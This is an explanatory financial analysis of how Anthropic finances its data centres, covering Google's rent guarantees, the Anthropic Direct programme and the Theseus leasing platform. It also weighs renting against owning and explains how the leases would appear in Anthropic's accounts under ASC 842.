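*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google's promises to cover tenants' rent grew from a maximum of $6.5 billion in September 2025 to about $44 billion by summer 2026. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that they had reached $48.0 billion by 30 September 2026, and that Google had agreed to provide another $27.7 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes the figures.

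Reporters often link these totals to Anthropic, but Alphabet does not name the tenants. Some of the support is for others, since $10.0 billion of the $27.7 billion is for Crux AI, a computing venture that Alphabet and Blackstone own together. The share that covers buildings for Anthropic is not public.

A guarantee helps Google sell chips, because Anthropic can only use them once a developer has borrowed enough to build a data centre for them. 张, relaying The Information, reports that Google internally estimates that its future chip revenue will far exceed the rent it might have to pay.

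A rough calculation makes that plausible. The $44 billion covered about ten projects with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, or about $18 billion of rent per gigawatt. Equipping a gigawatt of data centre with computers costs $25 billion or more, and a tenant might replace them twice during a fifteen-year lease. Google would receive only part of that spending, and the tenant could switch to another company's chips, but the possible sales are still large compared with a guarantee that Google may never have to honour.

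Guarantees also save Google cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure was almost $5 billion more than the cash from its operations. Building more data centres for Anthropic would have widened that gap, while a guarantee costs Google nothing unless a tenant defaults.

Sean reports that if Google had to pay, it could move into the building or sublet it. That is valuable to a company short of space, and Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. Google also receives warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, from some of the developers it helps. The warrants gain value if the developer does well.

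In the summer Alphabet valued its promises at $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum it could have to pay. To reach that figure, it estimated how likely the tenants are to default, when they might do so and how much it could recover. These are hard to estimate for companies as new as Anthropic. Defaults would also be most likely during a slump in demand for AI, when Google would have least use for the empty buildings.

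Google has another reason to help because it owns shares in Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of them under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion in further financing. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw that financing only if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies.

Amazon links its support to computing even more directly. It has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone under its contracts with Amazon. The money therefore helps Anthropic grow as an Amazon customer. Google's rent guarantees similarly help it sell its chips, but they support buildings that Google neither owns nor runs.

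### Anthropic Direct

Under the Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it, instead of buying the whole service from a cloud company. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus names Fluidstack as one of the companies that develop and operate these data centres.

The main attraction of Theseus is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and need compute for their own AI products. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first and might learn about its business from the computing it orders. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages". It presumably hopes to avoid paying a cloud company's profit margin, although it will have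 to pay landlords, chip lessors and operators instead.

Leasing directly also suits Anthropic's strategy of committing to buildings before chips. Anthropic orders computing 12 to 18 months before needing it, so it can choose the chips when it knows more about its models and which chips are best.

In exchange, Anthropic has to make sure the building and the chips are ready at the same time. If the building is ready first, Anthropic pays rent for an empty hall. If the chips arrive first, they sit idle while they age, and a six-month wait would waste a tenth of a five-year chip lease. A cloud provider normally handles this timing itself, and its customer waits for the service to begin.

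So far, the approach has not ended Anthropic's dependence on Google. Anthropic relies less on Google as a cloud provider because it can run Google's chips outside Google's own data centres. But Google still designs those chips and often guarantees the rent on the building, so Anthropic now relies on it more as a guarantor.

### Where Theseus fits

Theseus would supply the building for an arrangement like Anthropic Direct, much as TeraWulf will at Hawesville. Some of the entries below are inferences from how building leases usually work.

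| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who runs the chips | Who guarantees payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud contracts | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company or its supplier | The cloud company or its supplier | No known guarantor |
| SpaceX agreements | SpaceX or its landlord | SpaceX | SpaceX | No known guarantor |
| Fluidstack sites such as Lake Mariner | A developer such as TeraWulf | Probably a special-purpose vehicle, at some sites | Fluidstack | Google for the building rent, Broadcom for most of the chip debt |
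| Hawesville | TeraWulf | Anthropic or a company that leases chips to it (inferred) | Anthropic or its contractor (inferred) | Google, until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating |
| Theseus | Macquarie's funds and GIC, perhaps with minority investors | Anthropic or a company that leases chips to it (inferred) | Anthropic or its contractor (inferred) | Not disclosed |

If Theseus provides only buildings, Anthropic will still have to pay for the computing equipment, which by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate costs about twice as much as the buildings. It could use cash, another special-purpose vehicle like the one Apollo and Blackstone financed, or credit from a chip supplier.

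Investors seem willing to repeat the chip lease. Broadcom called the $35 billion deal the first on a platform it hopes will finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding to advance 20 GW data centre* lists both Anthropic and OpenAI among the intended customers, so Anthropic would have to share that financing with a rival. Nobody has announced chip financing for a Theseus site.

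The partners have disclosed two clear differences from the Fluidstack sites. Anthropic will rent directly from Theseus, rather than through a company that rents the building and resells computing. Theseus's owners are also long-term investors with data centre experience, whereas TeraWulf and Hut 8 began as bitcoin miners and have had to borrow most of the cost of their buildings.

Anthropic already relies on Fluidstack to install and run chips elsewhere. For Theseus, it could hire Fluidstack again or do more of the work with its own staff.

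Theseus might also give Anthropic more choice of chips. Google has little reason to guarantee the rent on a building full of Nvidia's processors, so a building that depends on Google's guarantee will probably hold Google's chips, at least at first. If Macquarie's funds and GIC are willing to rely on Anthropic's own promise to pay, Anthropic could install chips from Amazon, Nvidia or AMD. This advantage would disappear if Theseus's lenders insisted on a guarantee from Google, and would shrink if a building's design suited only one kind of chip.

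A platform could also save time. Anthropic has had to negotiate with a different developer for almost every campus. With Theseus, it could agree the main terms of a lease once and reuse them at each new site, with the same investors supplying most of the equity. Anthropic would then depend more heavily on one landlord, though it has several other developers to turn to.

Theseus will not help with Anthropic's immediate shortage of compute. Even at Hawesville, which already has power lines, Anthropic will wait about a year or more between signing the lease and getting the first capacity. Theseus began without a site, so opening in 2028 would be quick. Until then, Anthropic will depend on its cloud contracts, SpaceX and the buildings that other developers have already started.

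Theseus's buildings would matter more as those contracts expire. The SpaceX agreements end in 2029 at the latest, and the current commitments to Google and Microsoft end in 2033. A Theseus building that opened in 2028 on a twenty-year lease would be available until 2048, but Anthropic would owe rent on it long after most of its current cloud commitments had ended.

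## How much capital does renting save Anthropic, and why not own?

Renting one gigawatt of data centres from Theseus would spare Anthropic about $13 billion of building costs, or about $3 billion of its own money if it would otherwise have borrowed three-quarters of the total. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after selling shares to the public in November 2026, so a shortage of money cannot be the main reason to keep renting.

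### How much money Anthropic has

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, against revenue of $16.3 billion and compute costs of $8.9 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centre buildings cost $13 billion a gigawatt. At that price, $482 million would pay for the buildings of a 37-megawatt data centre, less than a tenth of Hawesville's planned size.

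Anthropic's business roughly covers its own costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at $3.9 billion. That figure must exclude money from investors, because the two funding rounds Anthropic announced in that period were worth $95 billion. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The company attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

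Some headlines gave much larger losses. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put them at more than $80 billion for the year. Nearly all of that came from notes that convert into Anthropic's shares. The recorded cost of these notes rose with the company's value, but no cash left the company.

Almost all of Anthropic's cash came from investors. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The second figure is probably the balance on 30 June, when the accounts in the October prospectus end. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June.

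The amended prospectus gives a higher figure of $146.6 billion at 30 September. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this includes an available credit line as well as cash and short-term investments. SentiSense's *Anthropic's IPO roadshow slips to mid-October* reported that Anthropic was finalising a $15 billion credit facility. If that is the credit line, Anthropic's own money was nearly $132 billion and hardly changed over the summer.

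The best-known figure for the November share sale is $81.3 billion, the price of 980 million shares at $83 each, from The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) set the price, it disclosed that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of those shares, so about $2.0 billion went to them instead of to Anthropic. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 20 November. Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of shares privately.

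| Part of the sale | Money for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's shares in the main offering | $79.4bn |
| Extra shares for the banks | $12.2bn |
| Private sale | $26.0bn |
| Total, before fees | $117.6bn |

Together with the $131 billion, that makes about $249 billion, minus fees and anything Anthropic has spent from its reserves since the summer. When it announced Theseus in August, Anthropic had about half as much and could not be sure how the share sale would go.

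### What owning would cost

The partners have not disclosed how much Theseus will build, so any estimate must assume a size. The estimates below cover sizes from half a gigawatt, a little more than Hawesville, to five gigawatts. They use Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures of $13 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power supply and $28 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment.

| Assumed size | Buildings and power supply | Anthropic's share if it borrowed 75% of that | Computing equipment |
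|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW | $6.5bn | $1.6bn | $14bn |
| 1 GW | $13bn | $3.3bn | $28bn |
| 3 GW | $39bn | $9.8bn | $84bn |
| 5 GW | $65bn | $16.3bn | $140bn |

*Illustrative figures, not Theseus's terms.*

Renting the buildings would save Anthropic the amount in the second column if it would otherwise have bought them with cash, and the amount in the third if it would otherwise have borrowed. The saving would be smaller if Anthropic put up some of the equity that Macquarie's funds and GIC have not promised to provide. It would be about 15% larger if Theseus's buildings cost as much per gigawatt as TeraWulf plans to raise for Hawesville.

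The last column is not a saving if Theseus provides only buildings. Deals like the $35 billion chip lease save Anthropic far more capital per gigawatt than Theseus could.

Even five gigawatts of buildings would take only about a quarter of Anthropic's cash. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Anthropic's capacity growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. Buildings for the last ten gigawatts would cost about $130 billion, and the equipment another $280 billion. Anthropic could pay cash for the buildings, but not for the equipment as well. If it borrowed three-quarters of the cost of the buildings, its own share would be about $33 billion, an eighth of its cash. Cloud companies will supply some of this capacity, so owning the rest would cost less than these figures.

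### Keeping the money for other things

With $41 billion, Anthropic could build and equip one gigawatt of data centres, or equip nearly one and a half gigawatts in rented buildings.

This argument was strong in November 2025, when Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan with Fluidstack. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Other companies have since taken on nearly $50 billion of debt for the buildings and chips, more than five times that revenue. Anthropic would have struggled to borrow that much itself.

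The argument that renting frees capital for chips had weakened by the time of Theseus. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, and it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Lenders were also willing to finance its chips. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for companies like Anthropic. If so, saving a dollar on buildings does not necessarily get Anthropic another dollar's worth of chips, because it could have leased those chips anyway.

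Cash is still useful to Anthropic as a reserve. By early November it had promised to spend about $900 billion, roughly three and a half times its cash, mostly on computing. Its landlords and lenders want to know that it could keep paying through a bad year. A company can spend cash at once, while a half-finished data centre could take many months to sell and might fetch a poor price. Long leases weaken a company's credit too, but the company keeps its cash until the rent is due.

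### Buying too little or too much

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. It also tells investors that it will make investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Williams, however, warns that if demand for Anthropic's products is close to its peak, the company could struggle to pay for what it has already ordered.

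Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described data centres as a cost to keep down. In December 2025 he said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", explaining that revenue appears in black in a company's accounts and a data centre in red (reprinted in Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's response to the uncertainty is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Buildings take the longest to arrange, and chips make up about two-thirds of the cost. Committing to the buildings first lets Anthropic order fewer chips if demand is lower than expected.

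Anthropic could also follow that strategy with a building it owned, by waiting to order the chips. But renting lets it reserve many more buildings at once, because a tenant usually pays nothing until the landlord delivers. Building one gigawatt would cost Anthropic $13 billion. At an annual rent of 12% of that cost, the same money would cover the first year's rent on about eight gigawatts.

Renting also does little to protect Anthropic if it reserves too many buildings. A tenant with a twenty-year lease must keep paying for an empty hall or find a subtenant, while an owner can sell it. Renting limits what Anthropic spends at the start, but its total commitment can be just as large as an owner's.

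### Getting buildings sooner

Anthropic is turning customers away, so opening data centres sooner is worth a great deal to it. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that every server Anthropic switches on sooner "could be wildly profitable", and Parekh estimates the gain from opening a month early at $1.3 billion.

A rough calculation for one gigawatt gives a lower but still large figure. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its spending on compute by about $7 billion, or $2.4 billion a month. If it was using about three gigawatts, a guess between its capacity in 2025 and its target for 2026, each gigawatt earned about $0.8 billion a month after compute costs. Staff costs, other expenses and lower prices would reduce that figure. But Anthropic uses part of its capacity to train models, so the part that serves customers earns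 more than the average.

Developers can often open a building sooner than Anthropic could because they already control a suitable site. Epoch AI points out that an empty plot is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order. Many companies hold such sites, so Anthropic can rent from several of them and have buildings under way in different places at once, without first hiring a large construction department.

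Theseus benefits less from this than Anthropic's other leases do. TeraWulf had a former smelter with power lines, whereas Theseus still has to find sites. Macquarie's funds sold Aligned, including its data centres and development business, three weeks before the announcement. Macquarie and GIC know how to find land and oversee builders, but they have not disclosed any site that Theseus could use straight away.

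Anthropic could also get some of this help without becoming a tenant, by hiring a developer to build for a fee or buying a site that already has power. But the best sites are scarce, and their owners may prefer twenty years of rent to a quick sale. If an owner will only lease, Anthropic has to rent or wait.

### Does outside money cost less?

Supporters of renting can also argue that infrastructure investors accept lower returns than Anthropic's shareholders, who bought into a fast-growing AI company hoping for much more than a building's steady income. If a pension fund would finance the data centres for a return of 8% or 10% a year, it would be wasteful to spend shareholders' money on them.

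Most of the cheap money in these projects is debt, however, and an owner can borrow too. Anthropic could put a building in its own special-purpose vehicle and borrow against the building. Lenders would be relying on Anthropic's payments in either case, and Google could guarantee a loan as easily as it guarantees rent. Cheaper equity matters less because the projects use so little of it. If a gigawatt needs $3.3 billion of equity, and Macquarie's funds and GIC would accept a return three percentage points lower than Anthropic's shareholders want, the difference would be about $100 million a year. That is less than Anthropic would gain by opening the building a week earlier.

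Recent rents also suggest that landlords are not accepting low returns. Suppose the $10 billion building in the earlier example is worth half its cost after 15 years. Annual rent of 10% of cost would then earn the owners about 10.5% a year on their equity, and rent of 12% would earn them about 16%. River Bend's rent starts at about 11% of cost and rises each year, and Hawesville's averages about 16% of cost.

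Whether renting is worth it depends on that rent and on Anthropic's cost of capital. The figures below apply the example to one gigawatt of buildings costing $13 billion.

| Anthropic's cost of capital | Extra cost of renting, if rent is 10% of cost | Extra cost of renting, if rent is 12% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.6bn | $6.3bn |
| 7% | $1.2bn | $3.6bn |
| 9% | Renting is $0.7bn cheaper | $1.4bn |
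| 11% | Renting is $2.3bn cheaper | Renting is $0.4bn cheaper |

*Illustrative figures in today's money, for a 15-year lease on a building that ends up worth half its cost. They leave out tax.*

Anthropic has not published its cost of capital. Lenders without Broadcom's support charged 8.5% in the chip lease, and Broadcom charges 9% on deferred rent. Shareholders normally expect higher returns than lenders, so the figure is probably 9% or higher. But spare cash held in short-term investments earns much less, so 5% or 7% might be fairer for a building that Anthropic could pay for with that cash.

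If Anthropic's cost of capital is 7% and rent is 12% of cost, renting would have to bring the building into use about four and a half months earlier to make up for its extra cost. With a 5% cost of capital, it would take about eight months. With a 7% cost of capital and rent at 10%, six or seven weeks would be enough. A developer with a powered site could easily save Anthropic that much time. Theseus would find it harder, so the case for renting from Theseus depends more on its owners charging a modest rent.

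### The case for owning

Anthropic has the cash to own the data centres, and it could raise more by selling new shares with little dilution. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November sale, $13 billion of new shares would be less than 1% of the company. The shares closed their first day of trading higher, giving Anthropic a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

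An owner also keeps the landlord's profit. With rent at 12% of cost and a cost of capital of 7%, Anthropic would save about $3.6 billion per gigawatt by owning, provided it could build as cheaply and quickly as a developer. It may not be able to, because it has little experience of building data centres. A six-month delay would lose it about $4.8 billion in earnings, more than it would save by owning.

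The owner's other advantage is keeping the residual value. Chips and cooling systems go out of date, but land with permits and a large power connection may become more valuable if power stays scarce. Much of Theseus's value will come from Anthropic's promise to rent, but the owners will receive the gain if the buildings are worth more in the 2040s than they cost, and bear the loss if they are worth less.

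Owning would let Anthropic borrow against its buildings when it needed cash. This would be useful in ordinary times, but much less so in a crisis. If demand for AI collapsed, lenders would see AI data centres as poor collateral at the time Anthropic most wanted to borrow.

Anthropic could get some of these gains without buying whole buildings. If it took 20% of the equity in a one-gigawatt Theseus project, it would invest about $650 million and receive a fifth of the owners' profits. It could also negotiate a right to buy the building at the end of the lease. The announcement doesn't rule out either arrangement, but none of the partners has said that Anthropic will have one.

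### What "its own data centers" means

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases data centres from outside partners. Forlini describes this arrangement in *Fortune*'s article on Anthropic's prospectus. The headline, which says that the company plans to "set up its own data centers", could easily be read to mean that Anthropic will buy them. They will be its own in the sense that they are dedicated to its work. Nolan uses "own" in the same way when she calls Anthropic Direct the company's "own dedicated infrastructure".

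Anthropic also states in its prospectus that it expects a growing share of its spending on compute and infrastructure to take the form of capital expenditure and other commitments, "including lease obligations", as Global Data Center Hub reports. Because these commitments include leases, that share could grow without Anthropic buying any buildings.

Anthropic's capital expenditure will probably rise even if it keeps renting, because rented buildings need equipment. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to provide about $10 billion of computing equipment at Hawesville, roughly twenty times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic buys that equipment instead of leasing it, its capital expenditure will jump while TeraWulf still owns the buildings, so a higher total would not show that Anthropic had stopped renting. Purchases of land, or of a stake in a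 company that owns the sites, would be better evidence.

Anthropic began renting out of necessity, because in 2025 it had little money compared with its plans. Renting now looks more like a choice. Anthropic had about $131 billion available when it agreed to Theseus, and its prospectus two months later still described leasing as the way to expand. The leases it had signed by June begin between 2026 and 2028, and some of its agreements run for twenty years. Even if Anthropic started building its own data centres now, it would still rent most of its dedicated space at the end of the decade.

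Anthropic may still buy some buildings later. Owning will make more sense if its borrowing costs fall, if it has more cash than it can usefully spend on chips and research, or if a few months' delay no longer costs it billions of dollars. For now, speed is the best reason to rent, though Theseus hasn't yet shown that it can deliver data centres quickly.

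## How do rented data centres appear in Anthropic's accounts?

Anthropic normally records a rented data centre on its balance sheet when the landlord hands over the building, which can be years after Anthropic signs the lease. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. At 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Most long leases go on the balance sheet once the building is ready, although people often call leased data centres "off balance sheet".

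### From signature to handover

American companies follow the lease standard ASC 842, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2016. Under the previous standard, a company could rent a building for 20 years without recording the obligation as a liability if the contract counted as an operating lease. ASC 842 requires companies to record a liability for nearly all leases longer than a year.

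A lease is "not yet commenced" when the tenant has signed it but the property is not yet available. Signing it does not change the tenant's balance sheet, because the landlord has not yet provided anything, but the tenant describes the lease in the notes if it is large enough to matter to investors.

When a lease begins, the tenant records a lease liability, the present value of the rent it still owes, and a right-of-use asset, its right to occupy the building. Cape Fear Advisors cites this rule in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* to explain how Anthropic's chip lease could appear in its accounts. The asset and liability start out roughly equal and shrink to zero by the end of the lease.

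A lease commences when the tenant gets access to the building, whenever the first rent payment is due. If Theseus gave Anthropic a finished hall three months before rent was due, so that it could install chips, Anthropic would record the lease liability at the start of those three months. If a campus opens in stages, Anthropic would usually record the liability in stages too.

Anthropic's $19 billion commitment at Hawesville, for example, will appear only in the notes to its accounts for a year or more, until TeraWulf delivers the first capacity. The lease would then add about $10 billion to Anthropic's liabilities, assuming equal rent each year for 20 years and a 7% discount rate.

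### Payments that never become a lease liability

A tenant can choose to keep a lease of 12 months or less off its balance sheet, unless it is reasonably certain to buy the property. The lease's length includes any extension the tenant is reasonably certain to use, so the tenant cannot make a 15-year lease count as short by splitting it into one-year renewals.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, if they are leases, might qualify as short-term under the 12-month rule, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. Short-term compute contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss. It cost $5.0 billion, Rijo reports, or about half of the quarter's spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic may not define "short-term" by the 12-month rule, but the figure shows how much computing a company can buy without a long lease.

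The lease liability also excludes payments that depend on use, which the tenant records as expenses when they arise. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate power from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the cost. That bill could be large, but a lease liability would not include it. The liability usually also excludes the property tax and insurance that a tenant pays under a triple-net lease. It does include guaranteed minimum rent and fixed annual rent increases.

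Many cloud contracts are services, not leases. A contract contains a lease only if it gives the customer control over particular property, such as a building or set of machines. If Google can move Anthropic's work among its own computers, Anthropic is buying a service and records the cost as Google provides that service. Sean points out that Anthropic's payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as those companies deliver capacity, although the minimums are binding. Those minimums appear in the notes to the accounts as purchase commitments.

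A contract could contain a lease even if it is called a "service agreement", provided it reserved a specific hall of servers for Anthropic and let Anthropic decide how to use them.

Anthropic would find it hard to avoid lease accounting for the Theseus data centres, because they will be identifiable buildings designed for one main tenant. If Theseus's staff also run the cooling and security, Anthropic could treat that part of the bill as a service and leave it out of the lease liability.

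### Operating leases and finance leases

ASC 842 divides leases into two types. A finance lease resembles buying the property with a loan, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Both go on the balance sheet, but they produce different expenses. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests when it commences:

- The tenant will own the property at the end of the lease.
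- The tenant has an option to buy the property and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the property's remaining useful life. Companies commonly use 75% as the threshold.
- The present value of the rent, plus any final value of the property that the tenant guarantees, is substantially all of what the property is worth. The common threshold is 90%.
- The property is so specialised that the landlord is not expected to have another use for it when the lease ends.

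In the earlier example, a tenant rents a $10 billion data centre for 15 years at $800 million a year. If the building is worth what it cost and the tenant discounts the rent at 7%, the lease liability is about $7.3 billion, or 73% of the building's value. If the building will last 30 years, the lease covers half of its life. Both figures are below the usual thresholds, so this is an operating lease if the tenant has no right to buy the building and the landlord could let it to someone else.

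For an operating lease, the tenant normally spreads the total rent evenly over the term, so the expense is $800 million every year. For a finance lease, the tenant records a fifteenth of the right-of-use asset as an expense each year, or $486 million. It also records interest on the liability, which is $510 million in the first year and falls as the tenant pays off the debt.

| | Operating lease | Finance lease |
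|---|---|---|
| Liability at handover | $7.3bn | $7.3bn |
| Cash paid each year | $800m | $800m |
| Expense in year 1 | $800m | $996m |
| Expense in year 8 | $800m | $820m |
| Expense in year 15 | $800m | $538m |
| Total expense over 15 years | $12.0bn | $12.0bn |

*Illustrative figures, with rent due at the end of each year.*

Compared with an operating lease, a finance lease lowers profit before tax in the early years and raises it later. Operating profit is higher at first, because companies deduct interest after calculating operating profit. In year one, the tenant would report $314 million more operating profit with a finance lease, but $196 million less profit before tax.

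The type of lease also affects free cash flow, which investors usually calculate as cash from operations minus capital expenditure. For an operating lease, the whole $800 million reduces cash from operations. For a finance lease, only the interest does, and the other $290 million counts as repaying debt. Free cash flow would therefore be $290 million higher in the first year with a finance lease, although the tenant would have paid its landlord the same amount.

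### Which type would a Theseus lease be?

The example is an operating lease largely because its rent is low. At a 7% discount rate, a 15-year lease on this building reaches the 90% threshold when annual rent is about 9.9% of the building's value. River Bend's rent starts at about 11% of the project's cost, and Hawesville's averages about 16%.

| Lease on a $10 billion building | Lease liability | Share of the building's value | Likely type |
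|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years at $800m | $7.3bn | 73% | Operating |
| 20 years at $800m | $8.5bn | 85% | Operating |
| 20 years, starting at $800m and rising 3% a year | $10.7bn | 107% | Finance |
| 15 years at $1.0bn | $9.1bn | 91% | Finance |
| 15 years at $1.0bn, discounted at 9% | $8.1bn | 81% | Operating |
| 15 years at $1.2bn | $10.9bn | 109% | Finance |

*Illustrative figures, discounted at 7% unless the table gives another rate.*

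If payments rise by 3% a year, that is enough to turn the 20-year lease in the table into a finance lease. This matters because some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements have "initial terms of 20 years with annual escalators", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub.

A tenant uses the interest rate built into the lease if it can work it out, but it usually cannot, because it does not know what the landlord expects the building to be worth when the lease ends. In that case, it uses the rate it would pay to borrow a similar amount, with collateral, over a similar period. Anthropic has not published that rate for its buildings. If the rate were 9%, the 15-year lease at $1.0 billion would be an operating lease again.

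Hawesville looks more like a finance lease. If the $19 billion is all rent, its present value is about $8 billion to $10 billion, depending on the discount rate and how fast the rent rises. TeraWulf plans to raise only about $6 billion for the project. But the accounting test compares the rent's present value with the market value of the finished buildings, and a powered data centre with a scarce grid connection could be worth much more than it cost. For the lease to count as an operating lease, the campus would have to be worth roughly $9 billion to $11 billion.

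The Theseus leases could be either finance or operating leases. If the owners charge rents like those in other recent deals, a finance lease is more likely. The type will also depend on what data centres are worth when the first building opens, probably in 2028 or later. If values fall before then, the same rent would be a larger share of the building's value.

Macquarie describes the sites as "purpose-built", which makes the test for specialised property relevant. Accountants consider whether the landlord could sell or relet the building without a large loss, given the contract and the cost of alterations. A data centre with plenty of power and adaptable cooling could probably serve another AI company, but a hall that worked with only one kind of chip might not, especially after 15 years. A landlord that expected no further use for its building would normally charge enough rent to recover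 the whole cost, so the lease would probably reach the 90% threshold anyway.

A guarantee of the building's final value, like the one Meta gave for Hyperion, could also change the result. If the tenant in the $800 million example guaranteed that the building would be worth at least $5 billion when the lease ends, the guarantee would add $1.8 billion in today's money to the test and raise the total to 91%. The recorded liability might still be $7.3 billion, because the tenant adds only what it will probably have to pay under the guarantee.

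### How a building could appear before it opens

Two other rules could put a Theseus building on Anthropic's balance sheet during construction.

The first applies when a tenant controls a building that its landlord is still constructing. A tenant has control if, for example, it can take over the unfinished building by paying the landlord. It may also have control if it owns the land, or if the landlord can demand payment for work done so far on a building with no other use. A "purpose-built" data centre could help meet that last condition if its design is highly specialised.

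Suppose Anthropic controlled the $10 billion building while Theseus was constructing it, and Theseus had spent $5 billion so far. Anthropic would show an asset and an obligation of about $5 billion each, even though it had paid no rent. At completion, its accountants would treat the deal as if Anthropic had sold the building to Theseus and leased it back. If the lease was a finance lease, the deal would not count as a sale, and Anthropic would keep the building on its balance sheet and depreciate it as an owner would.

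Under the other rule, a company may have to include a special-purpose vehicle in its own accounts even if it owns few or none of the vehicle's shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors' article on the company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, a vehicle belongs in the accounts of the party that directs its most important activities and also bears losses or has a right to benefits that could be significant.

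It can be hard to judge whether a company must include a financing vehicle in its accounts, as Anthropic's chip lease shows. Atlas SP Partners owns the vehicle but supplied only about 2% of the money, Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, and Anthropic's rent pays for nearly everything. In July 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors said the vehicle's accounting treatment was something to watch. If Anthropic had to include the vehicle, the roughly $35 billion of debt would appear as Anthropic's.

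For a Theseus building with $7 billion of project debt and $3 billion of equity, Anthropic would record the $10 billion building and the $7 billion of debt. The lease would not appear in its consolidated accounts, because Anthropic would in effect be paying rent to itself. The accounts would show the equity as belonging to outside investors, except for any share Anthropic held.

That outcome looks unlikely for Theseus, since the Macquarie funds and GIC will own the platform and provide most of the equity. They will presumably make the main decisions and bear most of the losses. An ordinary lease at a market rent would not change this. The outcome would be harder to rule out if Anthropic took a large minority stake, had a right to buy at a fixed price or guaranteed the building's value.

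| Undisclosed term | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Length of the lease, the rent and its annual increases | Whether the lease is an operating lease or a finance lease |
| A right to buy the finished building | The type of lease, and possibly whether Anthropic includes the project company in its accounts |
| A right to take over an unfinished building | Whether the building appears during construction |
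| Who owns the land | Whether the building appears during construction |
| What Anthropic owes if it cancels before the building is finished | Whether the building appears during construction, if it has no other use |
| Anthropic's share of the equity and its voting rights | Whether Anthropic includes the project company in its accounts |
| A guarantee of the building's final value | The type of lease, and possibly whether Anthropic includes the project company |

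The parties can negotiate most of these terms with the accounting in mind. For example, Anthropic could give up a right to take over unfinished buildings to keep them off its balance sheet, but would then have less protection if a developer got into trouble.

### Why the reported totals differ

Reporters have put Anthropic's commitments at between about $270 billion and $900 billion. Most of these figures are accurate, but they measure different things.

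| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $321.4bn | 30 June 2026 | Leases not yet commenced, up from $50.2bn at the end of 2025 |
| $265.6bn | 30 June 2026 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments, up from $54.6bn at the end of 2025 |
| About $245bn | After 30 June | Further minimum obligations from new or amended agreements |
| $895.4bn | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases as of and after 30 September |
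| $900.9bn | Amendment of 10 November | An updated version of the $895.4bn |

Leases that had not yet started grew more than sixfold in six months, and purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold. Global Data Center Hub reports that the leases start between 2026 and 2028, so most should be on the balance sheet by the end of 2028 unless developers deliver late.

Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the prospectus overlap, so the first three figures may not make up most of the $895.4 billion, even though they add up to $832 billion. For example, an amended contract raised Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google by $6.8 billion. Adding the new commitment to the old one would count $114.5 billion twice.

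The later totals also cover a different period, and Anthropic paid some of its bills and signed more contracts between June and November. The research firm Sacra notes in *Anthropic* (2026) that the $895.4 billion includes short-term commitments as well as leases not yet commenced. These changes could account for the $63 billion difference, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much each contributed.

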